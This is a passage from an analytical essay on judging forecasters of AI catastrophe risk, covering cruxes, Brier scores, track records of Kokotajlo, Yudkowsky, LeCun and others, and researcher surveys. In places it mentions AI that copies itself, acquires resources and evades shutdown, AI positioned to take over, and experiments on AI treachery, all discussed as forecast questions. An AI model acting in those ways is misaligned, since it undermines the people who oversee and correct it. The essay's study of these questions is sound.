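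The last row was the best crux for bringing the camps together. It asked whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI had all three abilities "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
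| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining their two estimates gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find these abilities. The expected gap afterwards is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, which is roughly one point (about 5%) smaller than today's gap.

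The best crux narrows the gap so little because Yael's own probabilities give an expected future estimate of 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4, or 22.9%, which is what she believes now. If she expected the evidence to lower her estimate on average, she should already have lowered it. The gap shrinks only because the combined probability of 22% is lower than her own 31.5%. On this measure, a question can be expected to bring two people closer only if they disagree about how it will turn out.

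A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will one day put it at 1% or higher.

Participants also disagreed about what some results would mean. Some concerned participants thought the discovery of these dangerous abilities would be partly good news, because it would show that evaluators could catch them in time. They also disagreed about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%, and every sceptic's estimate was below the lowest concerned one. Of all 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Someone could therefore forecast AI's economic impact perfectly and still not know whether to raise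 or lower their estimate of the risk.

Each group's most informative crux for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted alignment researchers. The median sceptic wouldn't have changed their own estimate if several leading alignment researchers had halved theirs.

These conditional estimates are shaky. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about an hour's work on a version of the same question, the median was 17%.

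### Why do the camps look alike in the short run?

In the XPT too, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when a wrong forecast is less likely to embarrass them. Someone who wrongly predicts a disaster for next year will soon have to explain the mistake, but she is unlikely to have to answer for a prediction about 2100.

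This may be true of some people, but an honest and careful person could also make forecasts that are ordinary in the short run and extreme in the long run. If she thinks AI will become dangerous in the 2040s, she should give a very low probability to a catastrophe by 2024. She may also expect the same test scores as everyone else, since her concern is about what happens after AI passes the tests.

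To tell these explanations apart, we need near-term questions on which her theory makes unusual predictions, and the 2023 study had some. The concerned group gave the finding about copying and shutdown a 25% chance, compared with the sceptics' 1%, so its members were willing to make distinctive predictions about events only seven years away. This is some evidence against the idea that they were avoiding tests of their views, though they were a different and much smaller sample than the XPT's.

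### Would it help to score more questions?

More questions would reduce the effect of luck, but they can't separate people who give the same answers, and they do little to separate people whose answers are close. If two forecasters say *p* and *q* on every question, and *q* is the true probability, the expected gap between their Brier scores is (*p* − *q*)². The earlier sample-size formula then gives about

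7.84 × 4*q*(1 − *q*) / (*p* − *q*)²

independent questions to detect the gap reliably. For the coding milestone, with forecasts of 65% and 70%, that comes to about 2,600 questions if 70% is correct. With forecasts of 1% and 25%, and 25% correct, about 100 would be enough. It is therefore much more efficient to ask about things like resistance to shutdown than to add another benchmark, although 100 independent questions of that kind would be hard to find.

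A single result can still be informative when the forecasts are far apart. If evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, the likelihood ratio will be 0.25/0.01, or 25, in favour of the concerned camp's picture of AI development. If they don't, it will be 0.99/0.75, or about 1.3, in favour of the sceptics' picture.

Measuring near-term accuracy perfectly wouldn't make it a more valid guide to the risk. If its true correlation with judgement about catastrophe is 0.13, scoring ten thousand questions will show which of two forecasters is better at predicting AI progress, but that forecaster will be the better judge of the risk only 54% of the time. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the 2023 study, it left open how far a camp that proves right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100. To decide that from the scores, someone also has to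 argue that the skill they measure is the one needed for the longer forecast, and the two camps disagree about which skill that is.

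## What do individuals' past predictions about scaling show?

When people vouch for someone's judgement about AI, they usually cite an essay or a remark that turned out to be right, and rarely tournament scores. To criticise opponents, they cite remarks that turned out to be wrong. Many of these predictions concern scaling, and some are older than any of the tournaments. They often come from the people whose views on the risk are most influential. But it is easy to pick only the predictions that support one's own side.

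### Which predictions should count?

Three rules exclude most of the weak evidence:

- *Date*: the person made the prediction before anyone knew the outcome, and hasn't reworded it since.
- *Clarity*: people in both camps could agree on whether it came true.
- *Whole record*: someone has counted all the person's predictions on the subject, including the forgettable ones.

People break the third rule most often. If 1,000 commentators each make one bold prediction with a 5% chance of success, about 50 will be right and look prescient. Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 have insight that raises their chance to 50%. About 10 of those 20 will be right, along with about 49 of the other 980. An onlooker who picks one of these 59 at random has a 17% chance of finding someone with insight.

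Her odds improve quickly if she waits for a second prediction. If all 59 make another equally bold prediction, she can expect about five of the insightful people to succeed again, but only two or three of the lucky ones. Someone with two successes therefore has about a 67% chance of having real insight.

Critics and admirers can also pick selectively from one person's record. If one person gets 32 of 40 predictions right and another gets only 12 right, a critic could list six mistakes by either of them and an admirer could list six successes, so neither list would show who was more accurate.

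### Who foresaw scaling?

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), 117 times as many as GPT-2. Soon afterwards the independent writer Gwern Branwen published *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which described a theory that most researchers then rejected, that simple networks will become ever more intelligent if they get enough computing power and varied enough data. He thought it possible and useful to build models with trillions of parameters. In a follow-up two years later, Gwern wrote that "the curves have not bent".

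Gwern was right about the direction, and he said so when that view was unpopular. But the essay came after GPT-3, so it can't count as a prediction of GPT-3's success. He admits that the success surprised him, because he had suspected that the gains from size were already starting to shrink. He also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an "arms race" between developers, and he was clearly wrong. His question about the 2020s, "sigmoid or singularity?", allows for both a levelling-off and an explosion. Anyone scoring the essay should use an archived copy, because he has edited the page over the years and it now links to work from 2025.

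The essay also credits the roboticist Hans Moravec, who decades earlier had extrapolated the falling price of computing and estimated that systems somewhat below human level would become feasible in the 2020s. His forecast easily passes the first rule, though "somewhat below human level" is vague.

Gwern used the success of scaling to dismiss most other experts. He wrote that AI researchers' comments on risk were "meaningless", because they would say the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. If so, their statements would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and an onlooker could ignore them. But Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, doesn't fit this description. He began to warn about extinction in 2023, after he saw what large language models could do.

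### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it year by year, each time guessing what would most plausibly happen next. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) extracts 35 predictions for the first three years and grades each one.

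| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

One of Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions was that by 2023 AI companies would earn back the cost of training a model within about a year. He also wrote that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run for longer before they answered, which is a fair description of today's reasoning models and agents.

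His wrong predictions include a surge of AI propaganda, an end to the chip shortage in 2024 and a separate internet for religious conservatives. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he had made his correct predictions by reasoning about the obvious next step for the technology, and that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

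Kokotajlo's reputation is better than these grades justify. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right" before it lists exceptions, whereas the evaluator judged 54% of the predictions fully right. The grades are rough, though. One person assigned them in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and included statements as vague as "the hype is building". He also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's. In Kokotajlo's defense, he never meant every detail as a firm prediction, and a detailed story is bound to get something wrong.

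It is hard to get this many specific claims right by luck, but many of them depended on the same assumption, that language models would keep improving. People also know about this essay because its predictions did well, and nobody has counted the similar essays from 2021 that have been forgotten.

### Did the same forecaster succeed twice?

Kokotajlo's next scenario is a better test because people were already watching him when he published it. *AI 2027*, which he and his colleagues released in April 2025, describes AI taking over all coding at a leading company and then advancing to superintelligence (far beyond human ability), both in 2027.

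Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026, when more data had come in. Their results varied widely:

- They expected the top score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- They expected OpenAI's yearly revenue rate to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.
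- They expected AI companies to be worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that in October.

They graded themselves, so their scoring choices matter. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, which they consider a worse measure. The result for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete also depends on the baseline. Progress was at 104% of the predicted pace compared with a typical run of their forecasting model, but at 66% compared with the graph they originally published, which contained an error. The published graph seems the fairer standard, since it was the one readers could check.

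#### The 2026 revisions

The group has since changed its forecasts several times. The table covers two milestones. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI that a company would prefer to a staff of the world's best human researchers.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is 2029 |
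| April 2026 | His median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

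Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. If we treat the estimate as a settled outcome, a forecast of 4% gets a Brier score of (0.04 − 1)², or 0.92, which is close to the worst possible. The group acknowledges that its model was wrong and discusses why. But the outcome isn't settled, because METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

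Weighting each forecast by how long it stood prevents someone who says 2027, then 2029, then 2027 again from claiming success just because one of those forecasts was right. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance for half a year and a 20% chance for the other half, and the event happens, her score is the average of the squared errors, 0.16 and 0.64, which is 0.40.

Kokotajlo's errors go in both directions. The evaluator thought his 2021 story underestimated what AI would be able to do, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and the August 2026 model predicted progress that was too slow. This is better than always erring in the same direction, and it makes his record one of the better ones on the pace of progress, although the second test went less well than the first.

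After METR's report, people revised other forecasts besides *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, thinks that AI systems could be in a position to take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also says that many sceptics haven't changed their minds. These are dated predictions about the near future, so by the end of 2027 they will be some of the most useful evidence we have of individuals' competence.

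### Predictions that scaling would stall

Sceptics have made fewer predictions that anyone can score. The best known is the title of cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's 2022 article in Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. If he meant that progress would soon become very slow, he was wrong, because AI has since exceeded most of the forecasts that experts made that year.

Marcus says he meant something narrower. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he called the article "right on the money", though he would soften the title slightly to make clear that progress in some directions isn't progress in all. He has long argued that language models would keep reasoning unreliably and inventing facts unless developers combined them with methods based on explicit rules and logic. He later conceded that he hadn't anticipated how well a system like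 Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, might work, but he thinks the article was otherwise "bang on".

AI's work in mathematics shows how hard it is to grade this narrower claim. Language models now draft proofs, and Lean, a system based on explicit logic, checks them. Marcus could call that the combination he recommended. His critics could answer that the language model does the creative work and Lean only confirms it. Both readings are possible because Marcus gave no date or measure for the wall.

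Another sceptical essay from the years after GPT-3, *larger language models may disappoint you*, contains a prediction that is easier to check. Its writer expected larger models to get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but to stay weak at it compared with their other abilities, and thought that "little will come of it". A lot has since come of it in mathematics. To defend the prediction, the writer would have to argue that today's systems aren't just larger, since developers also train them specifically to reason. The same essay predicted that larger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, but nobody can score that without an agreed definition of "smart".

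LeCun gave a much clearer test in a January 2022 interview. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. He chose this example himself, and it failed quickly, because by 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly. He can reply that a correct answer isn't real understanding of the physical world, and he still thinks current methods will stall.

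LeCun's record also includes an important success that his critics seldom mention. He used to compare intelligence to a cake, in which learning from raw, unlabelled data is the cake and the other kinds of training are the icing and the cherry. GPT-3 learned this way, and Gwern used LeCun's comparison to explain why it mattered. LeCun foresaw that this kind of learning would be central, but not how far it would go in language.

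#### Overestimates by the concerned

Hinton's most famous forecast erred the other way. According to *Nautilus*, he told a conference in 2016 to "stop training radiologists now", because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists five years later. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

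Hinton's remark shows that a great scientist can badly misjudge how soon a technology will change a profession. It is weaker evidence about the concerned camp as a whole, because he wasn't yet publicly warning about extinction when he made it.

### How bad is Yudkowsky's record?

The most thorough attack on a concerned person's record came from someone who shares some of the concern. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* in 2022, when he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits. Yudkowsky had recently written as if humanity was virtually certain to die, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view out of respect for him. He gives six examples:

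| Example | When | Can both camps settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity | Up to 1999 | Yes, it was wrong |
| His own small team would build a transformative AI, probably by 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Yes, it was wrong |
| A few programmers with little computing power would suddenly create an AI that took over the world | 2008 | In part |
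| The early arguments for AI risk were close to decisive | Early 2010s | No |
| "Coherence arguments" strongly supported the case for AI risk | Mid-2010s | No |
| He hasn't publicly acknowledged this mixed record | 2022 | It isn't a prediction |

*Coherence arguments* start from a theorem that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising some quantity. Some people infer from this that advanced AI will relentlessly pursue a goal. Critics reply that the theorem is of little use for predicting how AI systems will behave. A reader has to agree with Garfinkel about the arguments to count this example or the one above it as a mistake, so neither is an independent marker.

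The 2008 example comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought progress would depend more on computing power and data. Huge amounts of both have since proved essential, so Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong on that point. Gwern, who commented on the review, thinks Yudkowsky's view has still held up better than Hanson's, because a few dozen lines of simple code now solve problems in many fields that once needed separate systems. Christiano commented that progress had been gradual and widely shared, which was closer to Hanson's picture, but that Hanson's predicted dates looked bad. Garfinkel himself notes that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand that now looks like a dead end.

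It is still unclear whether progress will be sudden. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, Yudkowsky's view will look considerably better than it did in 2022, though the breakthrough will have come from a company with vast computing power rather than a small group with few resources.

#### How Garfinkel chose the examples

The review breaks the rule about whole records. Garfinkel himself calls the examples "cherry-picked" and says that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. In a later comment, he explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists years earlier to learn the history of the field, and had formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. When he wrote the review, he used the examples that first came to mind. He had planned to present them as the main beliefs behind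 each stage, but realised that he couldn't defend this and didn't want to spend the time on a full count.

He regretted not having explained this in the review. He also said he hadn't properly supported its conclusion that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other smart people who have thought about AI risk for a long time. And he might have dropped the example about coherence arguments.

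#### What did his critics say?

Oliver Habryka, who works closely with Yudkowsky's intellectual community, objected that the only two clear failures date from when Yudkowsky was about 20, and compared them to school essays. Yudkowsky had called the 2001 date "only a guess" and has since disowned his work from those years. Habryka still accepts most of the later, disputed claims, and he thought he could write a more damaging list about any other leader of the effective altruism movement.

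Garfinkel replied that few 20-year-olds decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then start an organisation to prevent it. The nanotechnology forecast also closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI. Another commenter pointed out that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from one's record. This seems right, although someone who explains what went wrong gives us some reason to expect fewer such mistakes from them.

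Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that others have cleaner records mainly because they never made large claims. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his general outlook very seriously. Garfinkel answered that original thinkers don't necessarily give reliable probabilities. Suppose someone had said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their estimates towards that figure, but this wouldn't show that 50% had been reasonable.

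Ngo and Garfinkel are partly answering different questions. Someone who wants to know which dangers deserve study should value originality highly. Our onlooker wants to know whether the risk is nearer 20% or 0.12%, so calibration matters more to her.

Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought the quality of a person's arguments matters at least as much as their record. That may be true for people who can judge the arguments, but our onlooker can't judge them yet.

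Two clear failures in a public career of more than twenty years are weak evidence on their own. Suppose 70% of good judges and 95% of poor judges would have at least two such failures if they had written as much as Yudkowsky from as early an age. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4 in favour of his being a poor judge. A full count of his predictions could change that ratio a lot in either direction, but nobody seems to have made one.

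A fuller count would include at least one later success for Yudkowsky. In late 2021 he and Christiano compared forecasts of whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance, and Christiano, who expected steadier progress, gave it 8%. AI succeeded, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Compared with the XPT's superforecasters, who gave a 2.3% chance a year later, the ratio is about 7. But Christiano is also worried about AI, so his comparison with Yudkowsky doesn't test one camp against the other.

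### Does foreseeing scaling go with worrying about AI?

People who were right about scaling include both worried and unworried ones, and so do people who were wrong about it.

| | Worried about an AI catastrophe | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Right about scaling | Gwern, Kokotajlo | Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Andrew Ng |
| Wrong about scaling | Yudkowsky (in 2008) | LeCun (on language models) |

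Some people's predictions are hard to classify as right or wrong. Hanson was right that computing power and data would matter, but he expected progress to take much longer than it did. Marcus denies that he was wrong.

The top right cell matters most because it shows that someone can expect rapid progress without expecting disaster. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, both expected more computing power to bring human-level AI. In his comments on Garfinkel's review, Gwern says that they take no interest in AI safety because they would welcome machines as humanity's successors. This is an opponent's account of their views, but if it is accurate, they expect the same outcome as the concerned camp and consider it good.

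Ng is a clearer example. He helped found Google's deep learning team in 2011 and pushed for much larger networks when few others did. In 2015 he compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Like Ng, most of the sceptics in the 2023 study expected very capable AI this century.

The table doesn't show how common each combination is, because the people in it were chosen as examples. To find out, someone would have to start from a list compiled without regard to the outcome, such as everyone who spoke at a large AI conference in 2019, and look up what each person had said about scaling and about risk.

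Even a large difference between the camps would be hard to interpret. Suppose that half of 100 researchers foresaw scaling. Expecting fast progress makes people more likely to worry, so 30 of those 50 join the concerned camp, compared with 15 of the other 50. Two-thirds of the concerned camp (30 out of 45) then foresaw scaling, but only 36% of the sceptical camp (20 out of 55) did. The concerned camp has a much better record of predicting scaling, even though the example assumes nothing about who is better at judging danger.

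Being right about scaling is evidence of good judgement about capability, and only indirectly of good judgement about danger. The success of scaling is weak evidence against Ng's judgement of danger, because his lack of alarm never depended on language models ceasing to improve.

A few predictions concern the danger more directly. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could profit from treachery, that the results would be confusing, and that people would argue about them. Collier thinks this happened a lot in 2025. But Kokotajlo's forecasts about propaganda failed, and the evaluator had the impression that his technical claims were generally more accurate than his claims about society. Whether a catastrophe happens depends partly on how society reacts.

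Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is the only one of these predictions with a date for a technology that would threaten human extinction, and that date has passed. It failed because the technology never arrived, so we didn't learn whether he was right about what people would do with it.

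## Do publications, citations and prizes favour either camp?

LeCun told Yudkowsky that scientists learn not to delude themselves by getting papers through peer review. LeCun passes that test easily, but his camp as a whole doesn't do noticeably better on it than the other. The most decorated researchers in deep learning disagree about the risk, and surveys of published researchers have found little connection between seniority and worry.

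### What does a publication record measure?

A typical machine learning paper proposes a way to build or train a system and reports the system's results on standard tests. Reviewers check whether the idea is new and whether the experiments support the claims. Someone who has published many such papers can probably tell a real advance from a fluke, and knows from experience how trained systems go wrong.

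Reviewers rarely ask authors to predict when AI will reach a given level of ability or how governments would react to an accident, and nobody has to retract a paper because such a prediction was wrong. A researcher can therefore have a successful career without finding out whether her long-range forecasts are any good. Her papers are evidence of how well she judges AI capabilities, and perhaps safeguards, but hardly of how well she predicts people's responses to a dangerous system.

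Citations mostly measure how useful other researchers find a piece of work. "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", which introduced a routine for training neural networks, has well over 100,000 citations, largely because researchers used the routine. The routine is an achievement, but it doesn't show that its inventors can foresee what neural networks will do to society.

### The prize-winners disagree

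Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In December 2024 Hinton told the BBC that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. Bengio told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, which is a view about how much risk to tolerate rather than an estimate of the risk. Hinton and Bengio both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, while LeCun still calls the fear of extinction wrong and destructive.

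The laureates' two-to-one split is only weak evidence for the concerned camp, because any three people who disagree will split two to one. Suppose that the camp with better judgement attracts 60% of top scientists. The chance that exactly two of three laureates are concerned is then 43% if the concerned camp has better judgement and 29% if the sceptical camp does, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Even this ratio overstates the evidence, because it assumes that prizes are a valid marker of judgement and that the three men, who have known each other for decades, formed their views independently.

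A longer list wouldn't favour either camp much more clearly. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, wrote an article on extreme AI risks with Bengio and Hinton in 2024. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 award, has argued that AI will succeed humanity and that people shouldn't resist this, so he is as hard to assign to either camp as Kurzweil. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes estimates of the risk from a wider group of experts, which range from effectively zero to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

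### What do published researchers believe?

We can learn more by asking everyone who publishes. In October 2023 the research project AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 responded, or 15% of those with working addresses.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
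|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Human-level AI has "extremely bad" effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median researcher gave 5%, which is about forty times the sceptical group's final median in the 2023 study and a quarter of the concerned group's, and so belongs to neither camp. But roughly two in five researchers gave at least 10%, so publishing at the leading conferences doesn't stop people from taking the risk seriously.

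An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), breaks down the answers about extinction:

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| Academia | 5% |
| Industry | 5% |
| First degree in North America or Europe | 5% |
| First degree in Asia | 10% |
| Had thought little about smarter-than-human machines | 5% |
| Had thought a lot about them | 9% |

Seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected human-level AI. Any difference in academic standing between the camps is probably small.

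Time spent on the question made more difference, though Grace and colleagues acknowledge that worried people may think about it more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found a link between concern and familiarity with AI safety, and the same doubt applies there. To find out which comes first, someone would have to ask researchers to estimate the risk, give a random half of them a month to study both sides, and then ask everyone again.

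#### A survey with a different question

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, seem to have found something quite different. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. To the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Overall, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

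These results don't contradict the median of 5%. A researcher can think there is a one in twenty chance of extinction and still worry most about propaganda, which she can already see. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. But the 5% median doesn't prove that researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

Other surveys have also produced different results with different wording:

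- In 2019, 524 machine learning researchers gave a median of 2% to extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI.
- In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.
- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts each choose their three top concerns for the years to 2030 from a list of 24. The most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, got 27%, when random choice would have given every item 12.5%.

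One survey result clearly favours LeCun, who doubts that scaling up current approaches will produce artificial general intelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% thought this unlikely. The result supports only his kind of scepticism about AI risk, not the kind that expects very capable AI.

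### Do computer scientists differ from everyone else?

In the first three surveys of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, computer scientists' forecasts mostly did not differ from those of economists and policy specialists. They should have differed if technical knowledge settled the dispute over AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Of the 408 comparisons (six pairs of groups on each of 68 forecasts), 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, which the institute considers close to what chance would produce.

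Chance alone should produce about 20 such differences. Finding 32 is unremarkable, because the same people answered all the questions and the comparisons are therefore not independent. If they were, 32 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the expected number. With about 76 people in each group, a comparison will also reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, but not one of 0.2.

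Two limits matter more for the dispute. The forecasts covered AI's progress and effects, not extinction. Also, only 20 of the 76 industry participants worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so "industry" here doesn't mean the companies that build the most advanced systems.

Some evidence suggests that those companies' staff do differ. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from such companies and from universities. The academics were more sceptical that AI would set off explosive growth by automating AI research. We can't estimate the size of the difference from 25 hand-picked people, but the difference concerns a question much closer to the disputed one than most of the panel's questions were.

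There is little evidence that academia and industry differ on risk itself. Both had a median of 5% in the 2023 survey. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% named existential risk as their main worry, a share that was also consistent across the two groups. However, people in industry were more likely to say that the public worries too much.

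In the XPT, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. The margins of error overlap heavily. The superforecasters' estimate was 0.38%. Since experts in other fields were also well above that, the AI experts' technical knowledge doesn't obviously explain their higher estimate.

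### Do credentials go with accuracy?

The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published as a book in 2005. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Over nearly two decades, they gave more than 80,000 probabilities. They typically assigned a probability to each of three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

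As a group, the experts did little better than someone who gave every answer the same probability, and worse than simple statistical extrapolation. Having a doctorate, many years of experience or access to classified information made almost no difference. The experts whom journalists quoted most tended to be more overconfident, which is relevant to an onlooker who mostly hears from the best-known people in each camp.

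Political forecasting may be unusual, because so much in politics depends on accidents. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran a test closer to academic work, published in 2018 as *Predicting Experimental Results*. They paid nearly 10,000 people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, with 18 kinds of encouragement. Some earned money for themselves, some earned it for charity, and others learned how well people had done before them. DellaVigna and Pope then showed 208 academic experts three of the results and asked them to predict the other 15.

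The experts' average forecast was very accurate and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. But none of academic rank, citations or experience with this kind of experiment correlated with accuracy. As a group, the academics made smaller errors than non-experts but were no better at putting the 15 treatments in order.

A study of 208 people can reliably detect a correlation of about 0.2, so it could have missed a weaker link between citations and accuracy. All the experts were also successful academics, and traits predict less among people who have already passed a strict selection. The evidence counts against ranking qualified people by their credentials, but neither study shows that training is useless. The specialists on nuclear proliferation were better than other people at forecasting it, even 25 years ahead.

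If citations correlated at 0.1 with judgement about AI risk, and one camp led in citations by a fifth of a standard deviation, its expected lead in judgement would be 0.02 standard deviations. A random member of that camp would be a better judge than a random member of the other camp 50.6% of the time.

#### How well do AI researchers forecast AI?

The 2023 survey also contains signs that publishing in AI doesn't make people careful forecasters of it. On average, respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Respondents' median probability was also higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction through AI for any reason, although the second includes the first. Different people answered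 the two versions of each question, so no individual was inconsistent, but random halves of a group with settled views shouldn't disagree like this.

They expected it to take 27 years before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. As Kai Williams reported in 2026, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came less than three years later. People may dispute whether some of the recent proofs met the survey's requirement that AI work without further human input, but 27 years was clearly much too long.

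Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts on AI, not on forecasting. They cite a warning from the XPT's organisers, who found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were far lower when people first saw examples of very unlikely events. Researchers are used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but some of the 5% answers could just mean "small".

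### When might a good record depend on one's view of the risk?

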